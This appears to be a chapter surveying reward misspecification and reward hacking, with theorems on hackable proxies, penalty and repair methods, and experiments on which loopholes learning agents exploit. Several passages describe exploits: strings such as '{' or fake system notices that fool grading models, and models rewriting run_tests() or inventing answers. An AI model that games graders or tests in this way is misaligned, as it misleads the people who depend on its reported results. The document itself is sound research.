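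In both cases the reward for one choice needs to depend on another choice, which the state does not record. Alice can solve this by adding the missing information to the state. If the state also includes how the robot left the other door, she can give a reward of 1 whenever the two doors differ. On the grid, she can add the previous direction to the state and give a reward of 1 for repeating it, which multiplies the number of states by about four. Adding memory helps most when the designer knows which small part of the past matters. Recording everything would require far more states, since an agent with four directions has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible histories after 20 moves. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

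Abel and colleagues define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They prove that some tasks of each kind cannot be expressed by a Markov reward. To estimate how common such tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed, and the share that could be fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People's real purposes are not random sets of policies, so the exact shares mean little. But people do commonly want "one or the other, I don't mind which", and a Markov reward can be unable to express that kind of request.

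They also give an algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, and searches for a reward under which the acceptable policies score higher. In one test, the acceptable policies were two very cautious routes past a fire, on a grid where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The agent quickly learned one of them with the constructed reward, but with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that differed slightly from both.

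But the algorithm needs a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and the designer of a complicated agent has neither. The model matters because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

A designer who wants a particular deterministic policy can nearly always write a reward for it, by giving 1 for the intended action in each state and 0 for any other. But a designer who can write that reward already knows what the agent should do in every state and doesn't need to train it.

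### Trade-offs, risk and what might have happened

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies tasks that people actually set. It requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just put the best one first. Training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the designer will usually have to use one of the others.

Their first theorem concerns tasks with several objectives. If any Markov reward reproduces the intended ranking of policies, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards, w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k, does too. Markov rewards therefore can't express any multi-objective task that a weighted sum can't express.

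Suppose the can-collecting robot serves two wings of a building, and the owner judges it by the wing it serves worse. One policy collects 10 cans from the east wing and none from the west, another does the reverse, and a third, which the owner prefers, collects 4 from each. If the reward is a weighted sum of the cans from each wing, with positive weights w₁ and w₂, the third policy scores 4(w₁ + w₂), but the better of the other two scores at least 5(w₁ + w₂). If both weights were negative, the robot would score highest by leaving every can on the floor.

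A single reward also cannot express the caps on average cost described in the previous section, except when the cap makes no difference or no policy can meet it. The robot that was allowed 0.05 rescues per run did best by searching on five of its ten low batteries and waiting on the other five. No penalty for rescues can make it prefer this mixture. Each search brings in 1.98 cans on average and carries a 1% risk of rescue, while waiting brings in 1 can, so the robot always searches if the penalty is below 98 and always waits if it is above. At exactly 98, every mixture of searching and waiting is equally good.

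The second theorem is about risk. A person might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this by applying a curved function such as the square root to the total, so that each extra point counts for less. Taking the square root of every reward does not have that effect. Rewards of 9 and 16 total 25, which has a square root of 5, while their own square roots add up to 7. Skalse and Abate prove that with a discount factor of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories alike must have returns related by

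G₁ = a + bG₂, with b > 0

where G is the return of a single trajectory. A designer can shift or stretch the return but can't bend it.

Including the running total in the state solves this problem. The designer can then give a reward of √(new total) − √(old total) at each step, and without discounting these rewards add up to the square root of the final total if the run starts from zero. Skalse and Abate acknowledge a similar exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one history can lead to each state. They object that building the new reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments. This objection has less force against a running total, because a program can keep one wherever it can count cans.

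A reward with memory still can't express what the owner with two wings wants if the owner compares averages. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before each run and then serves only one wing. It averages 5 cans for each wing, so the owner rates this policy at 5, but rates always serving the same wing at 0. Any expected reward, with or without memory, must score the coin-tossing policy midway between the two one-sided policies, so if they both score 0, it does too. A reward with memory could instead score the worse-served wing in each run, but that is a different goal, which the coin-tossing policy would fail every time.

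The third class is *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do rather than what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, a designer can express this task as an ordinary reward by listing the states from which the start is reachable, but no single reward expresses it in every environment. The shield for the water tank enforces a requirement of this kind, and it also needs a model of the environment.

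These tasks may still be learnable. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for many of them, which handle several rewards separately or keep track of risk. The results matter more for a designer who assumes that a single reward will capture the task if it is specified carefully enough. Most methods that learn a reward from people's judgements rely on the same assumption, since they fit one Markov reward to those judgements.

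### When a proxy reverses the true order

Now suppose that the task does have a true reward, but the designer can only write a proxy for it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether an increase in the proxy can ever come with a decrease in the true reward. They call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ *hackable* on a policy set Π if it contains policies π and π′ such that

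J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*. Two kinds of unhackable rewards are uninteresting. *Equivalent* rewards rank all policies identically, and a *trivial* reward gives every policy the same return, so an agent can learn nothing from it.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values more. They suggest that omissions are harmless as long as everything left out matters less in total than any single thing left in. This holds when the rooms left in are equally valuable, but not always. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.6. A proxy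 that leaves out only the kitchen scores the bedroom 0.5 higher than the attic. It therefore also ranks the bedroom above the attic and kitchen together, even though that pair is worth 1.6 to the owner.

Rooms are all-or-nothing, but most learned policies choose actions with probabilities, which changes the result. For example, a policy might make a single decision among three actions with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

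| Probabilities of the three actions | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The first three rows are the deterministic policies. The proxy gives the second and third the same value but never reverses the true order, so on this policy set it is imperfect and unhackable. The last two rows are mixtures. The proxy is higher for (0.5, 0, 0.5) by 0.1, while the true reward is higher for (0.4, 0.6, 0) by 0.2. Allowing mixtures therefore makes the pair hackable, even though neither reward function has changed.

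Two theorems generalise the example. Both use *visit counts*. The visit count F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and the return is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a)

summed over all states and actions. In the example the visit counts are just the three probabilities.

Like the theorem about world models, the first one covers any policy set Π that contains an open set (a policy together with all its small adjustments). If R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and neither is trivial on Π, then they are equivalent, so that for all π and π′ in Π

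J₁(π) < J₁(π′) exactly when J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

An imperfect proxy on such a set is therefore either hackable or useless. Like the proof for world models, this one compares directions of improvement, but it is simpler because the return is a weighted sum of visit counts. In the example, moving 0.1 of probability from the second action to the first and 0.5 from the second to the third raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true value by 0.2.

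Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help here either.

The second theorem covers finite policy sets. For any reward R₁ and any finite set Π whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, there is a reward R₂ that is not trivial on Π and not equivalent to R₁, and yet no π and π′ in Π satisfy

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

To find it, one changes R₁ gradually until it is about to reverse the order of some pair of policies. At that point the two policies are tied, as the second and third actions are in the example. The resulting reward function no longer shows which of the two R₁ ranked higher, but it does not reverse the order of any pair.

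The condition about the line corrects Skalse and colleagues, who required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this is not enough. With just two policies, a reward that is not trivial must prefer one of them, so it either agrees with R₁ completely or reverses it. The same happens with any number of policies on a line, because every such reward ranks them in order along the line, in one direction or the other. The correction excludes only degenerate cases and does not change the main conclusion.

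The size of the policy set therefore decides whether an imperfect reward can be completely safe. A company choosing among ten existing controllers has a finite set, and a rough score may rank them without any reversals. A neural network that can adjust the probability of every action has an infinite set. The second theorem guarantees only that some safe imperfect reward exists. The designer's proxy may not be one, as the robot that counted only the attic shows.

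### Rewards that leave something out

Neither theorem limits how much harm a reversal does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a common kind of imperfect reward that includes only some of the attributes people value, and finds that the harm can grow without limit.

In their model, an agent acts for a person in a world with limited resources, and each attribute of the world is a separate source of value. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which pursuing any incomplete proxy indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Skalse and colleagues summarise the result as applying when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before (decreasing marginal utility) and requires giving up more of something else (increasing opportunity cost).

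An example shows how these assumptions work together. Suppose an office wants clean floors, x, and quiet, y, and its true utility is ln x + ln y. The cleaning robot can achieve any combination with x² + y² = 100. The designer forgets about quiet and rewards ln x.

| Cleanliness, x | Quiet, y | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 1.96 | 3.91 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 2.20 | 3.67 |
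| 9.9 | 1.41 | 2.29 | 2.64 |
| 9.999 | 0.14 | 2.30 | 0.35 |
| 9.99999 | 0.014 | 2.30 | −1.96 |

The first row is the best the robot could do for the office. Moving to the second row raises the proxy by 0.24 and lowers true utility by the same amount. By the last two rows, each step adds almost nothing to the proxy and lowers true utility by more than two points. A robot that stopped at "clean enough" would do little harm, because almost all the loss comes from the last small gains in the proxy.

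The true utility falls without limit here because ln y has no lower bound, as if a complete absence of quiet were infinitely bad. With square roots in place of logarithms, it would start at 5.32 and never drop below 3.16, which is a substantial loss but not a catastrophe. How worrying the result should be for a real system therefore depends on whether the forgotten attribute is more like quiet or breathable air, and on whether the agent's actions really compete for the same resources.

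Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that outcomes can improve if the designer lets the reward refer to the full state of the world, or updates the proxy as the agent acts. The office manager who adds a term for noise after the second row, for example, has lost very little.

### Whether "hackable" is too strict

Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability counts every reversal between the proxy and the true reward, however small or unlikely, so it classifies nearly every proxy as hackable. They call it "arguably too strict". They also note that it treats behaviour with a high proxy reward and a low true reward the same as the opposite case, although only the first is worrying. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would give a low score to solving climate change, but there is no need to fear that training will lead the robot to do that. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain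 to be hacked.

The three-action example supports the objection. An agent that maximises the proxy completely will always take the first action, which is also the best one by the true reward, but the true value can fall during training. Suppose the agent learns by the kind of rule that trained AlphaGo's policy network, in small steps and with a separate score for each action, and starts with probabilities of 1%, 70% and 29%. At first the true value falls from 0.36 to about 0.35, because the rule pushes down the second action faster than the third, only because the agent tries it more often without reward. The true value then climbs towards 1 as the agent comes to choose the first action almost every time. A strict definition counts this brief dip as evidence against the proxy, just as it does the boat in the lagoon.

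One alternative is to ask how large a reversal can be. If the proxy is within c of the true reward for every state and action, then no return is off by more than c/(1 − γ), and a policy that the proxy prefers can be worse than its rival by at most

2c/(1 − γ)

For rewards between 0 and 1, with errors of at most 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is at most 2 points on a scale that runs to 100, which many designers would accept.

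The bound is reassuring only if the error is small everywhere and the task is short, because the agent can benefit from the same error at every step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of this repeated benefit. The agent can visit an instrumental goal, a state that matters only as a step towards something else, or go on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M but is followed by a very long wait. The proxy reward matches the true reward except that it gives M/20 at the instrumental goal.

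Suppose M is 100, the instrumental goal has no true value, and a full cycle through the terminal goal takes 1,000 steps. Completing cycles earns the agent 0.1 per step on average. Staying at the instrumental goal earns it 5 per step from the proxy, so it stays there, although this achieves nothing the designer values. Over 1,000 steps, an error of one twentieth of the main reward adds up to 50 times that reward. The boat in the lagoon also gained by repeating a small reward.

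So the strict definition overstates the danger of many proxies. Relaxing it to consider the size of the error in the reward can badly understate the danger, unless the relaxed definition also accounts for how often the agent can collect the erroneous reward.

### Staying close to a policy that works

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal in situations they know. They might use average speed to measure good traffic, for example, because fast traffic is usually good traffic on the roads they know. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reward as an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. Under the paper's definition, such a proxy is hackable only if a policy that maximises it earns a lower true return than the base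 policy.

This leaves out tiny reversals and focuses on whether training made things worse than before, which is what a practical designer wants to know. It also puts no limit on how wrong the proxy may be in situations that the base policy never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues found that realistic proxies can be arbitrarily wrong there, so a single error limit such as c is of little use.

In their traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which raised the average speed by keeping the motorway clear, but the drivers on the ramps never reached their destinations. The correlation that justified the proxy did not cover this behaviour, because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely.

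The remedy is to reward the proxy but penalise departures from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the departure by comparing how much of its time each policy spends on each state and action, μ(s, a), which is the visit count rescaled to add up to 1. The measure is the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it becomes very large when the new policy often does something that the base policy almost never did. Their main theorem, with returns rescaled in the same way, is

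[J(π) − J(base)] / σ ≥ (1/r) × { [J̃(π) − J̃(base)] / σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) }

J is the true return, J̃ is the proxy return, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The theorem applies only to policies that do nothing the base policy would never do.

The argument splits the proxy, measured in standard deviations, into a part that tracks the true reward, with weight r, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy, with weight √(1 − r²). A new policy can raise its proxy score through either part, but the remainder can add at most √(1 − r²) times the square root of χ². Any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

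The three-action example can show how tight the bound is. If the base policy picks each action a third of the time, the true value is 0.5, the proxy value is 0.33 and r is 0.87.

| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | at least +0.33 | +0.5 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | at least 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.56 | at least −0.11 | +0.2 |

Always taking the first action is far from the base policy, but the proxy gain is large enough to guarantee an improvement. That improvement does occur for the mixture on which the proxy was misleading earlier. The same pair of rewards is hackable by the strict definition but safe by this one, because maximising the proxy leads to the best action.

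Developers of language models already use a penalty of this kind in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements. Their usual penalty is instead based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which grows much more slowly than χ² when a policy does something the base policy very rarely does. It also compares the two policies' choices in each state but ignores how often each policy reaches that state. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives only slightly less insulin each time is close to the base policy by that measure, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee anything about the true return.

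They tested the penalties in five environments. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions. The diabetes proxy favours saving money on insulin. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes and gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. In the RLHF test, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

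| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | None given | 8.54 |

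In every environment, training on the proxy without a penalty produced a worse policy than the base policy. Adding the χ² penalty on visits improved on the base policy in all five. (In the RLHF test the two ways of measuring departure coincide, because the model gives a single reply.) In traffic and diabetes, the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11%, and a KL penalty on visits did somewhat better. In the tomato environment, the χ² penalty beat training on the true reward, which is possible because such training does not always find the best policy.

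These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. The designer must set the strength of each penalty, and the table reports each method at its best strength, judged by the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that freely would not need a proxy. The designer could use the strength given by the theorem, σ̃√(1 − r²), but finding r also takes some knowledge of the true reward, such as people's ratings of a sample of the base policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues found, however, that the χ² penalty on visits works over a wider range of strengths than the penalties on choices, so a poor guess does less harm.

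The theorem lets a designer avoid doing worse than the base policy, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement, and the base policy may be bad. In RLHF, even the stand-in for the true reward was a proxy for what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimisation.

The penalty also doesn't depend on why a strategy is unusual. If the base policy, in a single decision, chooses a certain move once in 10,000 times (the figure Google gave for a human playing Move 37), a policy that always plays that move has a χ² of 9,999. With r at 0.9, the proxy has to improve by about 44 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any benefit. The same threshold applies whether the unusual strategy is blocking an on-ramp or playing a brilliant move. Staying near a policy that works therefore helps prevent disasters,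 but it also gives up the most surprising discoveries.

### Repairing the reward from feedback

The penalty leaves a faulty reward in place and stops the agent from exploiting it too far. Designers usually prefer to fix the fault. They train an agent, watch what it does, edit the reward by hand and train again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this cycle. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction g that it adds to it:

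new reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

where s′ is the state that follows. The correction starts at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from a *reference policy*, which may be a simple heuristic or an older controller.
3. Ask people which trajectory of each pair they prefer.
4. Fit the correction to all the preferences collected so far.

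The method assumes that people's choices follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends on the difference between their returns. If one trajectory's return is 2 points higher, the probability that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

Preferences alone do not determine how to correct a proxy reward. Suppose the boat's score gives 100 for circling in the lagoon and 60 for finishing the race, and people prefer the finish. Either raising the reward for finishing or lowering the reward for circling could fix the ranking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steer the method towards lowering rewards, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that rewards something too highly. Their training objective discourages corrections to the trajectory that people preferred, and any correction where the proxy already ranks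 the two trajectories as people do. Both effects weaken over the rounds, so the method can still learn to raise a reward if the proxy turns out to set it too low.

A proxy reward may be wrong about only a few transitions, even when the policy it produces is terrible, so repairing it could take far fewer judgements than learning a reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that this held on a standard set of reward-hacking benchmarks, where their repair method matched or beat every alternative they tried. They also prove that a variant with extra exploration learns about as efficiently as an earlier method with guarantees. The proof covers only small environments where the true return is a weighted sum of known features.

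The χ² penalty needs a base policy that is already good, because the agent must stay close to it. Repair can use a mediocre reference policy, which only has to provide a contrast that reveals what is wrong with the exploit. Repair can also leave an unusual strategy alone if people like the result, whereas the penalty discourages it regardless.

Repair depends instead on the people who compare trajectories. In the experiments, a program generated the preferences from the Bradley–Terry model, so they contained random errors but none caused by misunderstanding a trajectory. Real evaluators approved of a robot hand that hovered in front of a ball. If they had been comparing trajectories for this method, they would have confirmed the faulty reward. The cycle also resembles the rounds of exploits and patches in SocioHack, where a weak patch led to a similar exploit. A learned correction may generalise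 better than a written prohibition, because it can lower the reward of similar transitions that nobody has complained about yet, but how far it does so has to be tested.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) proposes an agent that gives the reward less weight when its several estimates of an action's value disagree, or when annotators score the same behaviour differently. The estimates are all trained from different starting points. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking than with standard methods, in grid worlds and simulated robots. The annotators were also simulated here, and Singha assumes that the error in the reward is never larger than the disagreement suggests. That is plausible for an ambiguous task or an unfamiliar situation, but it fails when everybody is confidently wrong, as the evaluators may have been about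 the hovering hand, because there is then no disagreement to make the agent discount the reward.

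## Which loopholes a learning agent finds

Many loopholes in a reward never affect training, so a designer repairing the reward wants to know which ones matter. Training can make an exploit more common only if the agent first produces it and the grader then rewards it. The same is true of intended behavior. Popov and colleagues' robot arm, for example, almost never finished a stack by chance, so it almost never earned the reward for one.

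### Exposure

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) turned this condition into a prediction and tested it on judges, which are language models that grade answers. Their judges compared a policy's answer to a maths problem with the correct answer. Some judges of this kind accept a lone "{" as correct, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

A list of such weaknesses does not show which ones a policy will learn to exploit. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a policy never learned to exploit a judge that accepted many of these strings, but a policy did exploit a more accurate judge that researchers had built from the first one.

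They define the *exposure* of a pattern as the number of rewarded exploits to expect in one step of training:

exposure = N × p × a

N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 75% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.01 × 0.75 = 1.92. A pattern that the judge always accepts but the policy produces once in 10,000 responses has an exposure of 0.026, or one reward every 39 steps. Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

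### Fourteen patterns and seven judges

They collected 14 patterns, including random characters, the single word "True", a fake system notice and a bare claim that the answer is correct. They submitted each one to seven judges on 471 problems and recorded how often each judge accepted it.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. On its own, it produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so a pattern that was rare in one version was common in another.

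They then did 36 training runs of 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Three of the runs used a policy without planted patterns. A hidden program checked which answers were correct. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers with that pattern had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, all with planted patterns.

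| Patterns ranked by | Runs in which the policy exploited the top-ranked pattern first |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Policy's production rate alone | 2 of 12 |

A random guess among 14 patterns would be right in about one of the 12 runs. In five runs, the first pattern to take hold had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest production rate.

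Exposure also explains why the more accurate judge was exploited more often. It accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the judge it came from. When trained on hard problems, the same starting policies learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other judge in only one. The accuracy figures, 97.9% and 93.3%, were measured on ordinary answers, which almost never contain such strings.

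The 12 successes are less independent than they look, because they come from only three starting policies. Lyu and colleagues added six runs, each with its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern and either the acceptance rate or the production rate pointed to the other. Exposure was right all six times. Two of the runs show how:

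| Run | Pattern | Share of responses | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Took hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| A | Claim that the answer can be proven | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| B | Claim that the answer can be proven | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| B | Message posing as a system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

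In the main runs, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation took hold. The fitted curve gives about step 144 for an exposure of 1.92 and step 68 for an exposure of 4. A policy apparently needs a few hundred rewarded exploits before exploitation spreads. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs, but 1.92 is not a general safety limit, because the curve gives about step 575 for an exposure of 0.5. A pattern that had not taken hold after 300 steps might do so in a longer run.

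Exposure has less of an advantage over acceptance rate in predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a pattern that took hold had a higher exposure than one that did not in about 97% of comparisons, and a higher acceptance rate in about 94%. A designer who wants to close every dangerous loophole could do nearly as well by looking only at the judge, at least when the patterns are as common as they were here.

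Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with one pattern blocked, to imitate a patch. In two of them, they blocked the pattern the agent had exploited first, and another replaced it, 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other. This is a small-scale example of Arbital's nearest unblocked strategy, except that the replacement was the next exploit to collect enough reward, whether or not it resembled the blocked one. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs.

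### Why hard problems matter

Twelve of the main runs used problems that the untrained policy solved five to seven times in eight attempts. None of these runs led to exploitation, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4. All exploitation occurred on problems that the untrained policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts.

The explanation lies in how the training method turns rewards into updates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the policy answer each problem several times, here eight, and compares the answers with one another. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer gets an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, of

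√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

An exploit gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only accepted answer of the eight, as may happen on a hard problem, and 0.54 if it is one of six accepted answers, as may happen on an easy one. Early in training, the average advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

For training to reinforce an exploit, the judge must also accept it more often than the average answer. The exploitable judges accepted roughly 20% of all answers on hard problems and 65% on easy ones. A pattern that gets past the judge 60% of the time is therefore far above average on a hard problem but slightly below average on an easy one, where training would make it rarer. This explains the one wrong prediction among the runs with a blocked pattern. The pattern with the highest exposure got past the judge 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the average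 answer, so it had almost no advantage.

The two sets of problems differed partly in source as well as in difficulty, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of difficulty. But the mechanism follows from the formula, and it suggests that designers should worry most about loopholes in tasks that a model cannot yet solve as intended.

### Takeovers that exposure did not predict

Exposure describes only the starting policy, which training soon changes. In six runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, sometimes even though its exposure was far too low for it to take hold first. In two runs against the same judge, "{" took hold at step 40. "Thought process:" followed at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and had replaced "{" by step 300.

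Once an exploit makes up most of each group, the average reward rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still spread. The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and "{" 69% of the time. In all six runs, the later pattern had the higher acceptance rate. A higher rate helps a pattern only if it still appears in the policy's answers. In run A in the table above, the pattern that the judge accepted 90% of the time disappeared before it could take over. Over a long run, the judge's acceptance rate may therefore matter more than exposure suggests.

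The experiment used one small policy and maths problems with whole-number answers, and the researchers had planted most of the patterns themselves. A larger policy might produce exploits outside the 14 families. Designers cannot compute the exposure of an exploit they have not thought of, so they have to search for candidates deliberately. Checking the candidates then takes few samples. In the experiment, 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one training run, were enough to find every pattern that could have taken hold.

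### Predicting when exploits take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict when exploitation becomes dominant, whichever exploit is involved. They define the *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are exploits. Their models write solutions to programming problems. In the main environment, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but does not show its code. A model can therefore collect full reward by writing its own version that passes any solution.

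The share of exploits before training did not determine when exploitation set in, and some policies that started with a higher share took longer to reach the halfway point. This is compatible with the results on exposure, because Lyu and colleagues mostly compared patterns within one run, where everything else was equal, whereas Deng and colleagues compared runs that differed in the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem, the learning rate or the size of the model.

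SimHack is a simulator that represents a model by its probabilities of producing a correct answer, an exploit or something else on each problem, rather than by its weights. At each step it draws attempts from these probabilities and then updates them, and a rewarded exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fitted the size of these effects to ten real runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted the onset of exploitation for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training plans not used in the fitting, and compared the predictions with real runs.

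| Method | Average error in the typical onset | Rank correlation across plans |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same plan | 23.5% | 0.67 |

If the real onset were at step 200, an error of 11.3% would be about 23 steps. The simulator could be more accurate than five real runs because the onset varies so much between runs that five give only a rough idea of the typical one. One plan has an error of exactly zero for both methods, probably because its runs never reached the halfway point and Deng and colleagues assign the final step to such runs. Without that plan, the average errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%, and SimHack would still be more accurate.

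Four problem orders that the researchers chose with the simulator delayed the onset of exploitation by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. Starting with the easy problems, a common practice, made exploitation begin earlier. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems then come last, when correct answers are rare and compete little with exploits, which fits what Lyu and colleagues found. Allowing more attempts per problem also made exploitation begin earlier, presumably because the model had more chances to stumble on the exploit.

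A better order delays exploitation but leaves the loophole open. It is useful if the designer stops training before exploitation begins, which requires a program that can recognise the exploit. Fitting the simulator also requires such a program, as well as several complete runs on the same problems. SimHack can therefore help when a known loophole is difficult to close, but designers can't use it to detect loopholes they don't know about.

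### How often reasoning models use loopholes

Lyu and colleagues had to plant exploits because their small policy almost never produced any. Larger models produce some without such help. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures how often they do so in eight settings, each with a loophole. In one, a model had to complete several written tasks, but the file for one task was empty, and the grader checked only whether every answer had the right format. The model counted as gaming the specification if it invented an answer without mentioning the empty file. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording a sale that did not qualify. Two settings asked for code that passed a set of tests in which one test expected a wrong result.

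They tested commercial models including Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Each used loopholes at least sometimes in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and the two Claude models least often. Their developers have all since released newer models, so the ranking may be out of date. But the behaviour has not disappeared, since METR found a record rate of cheating in the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

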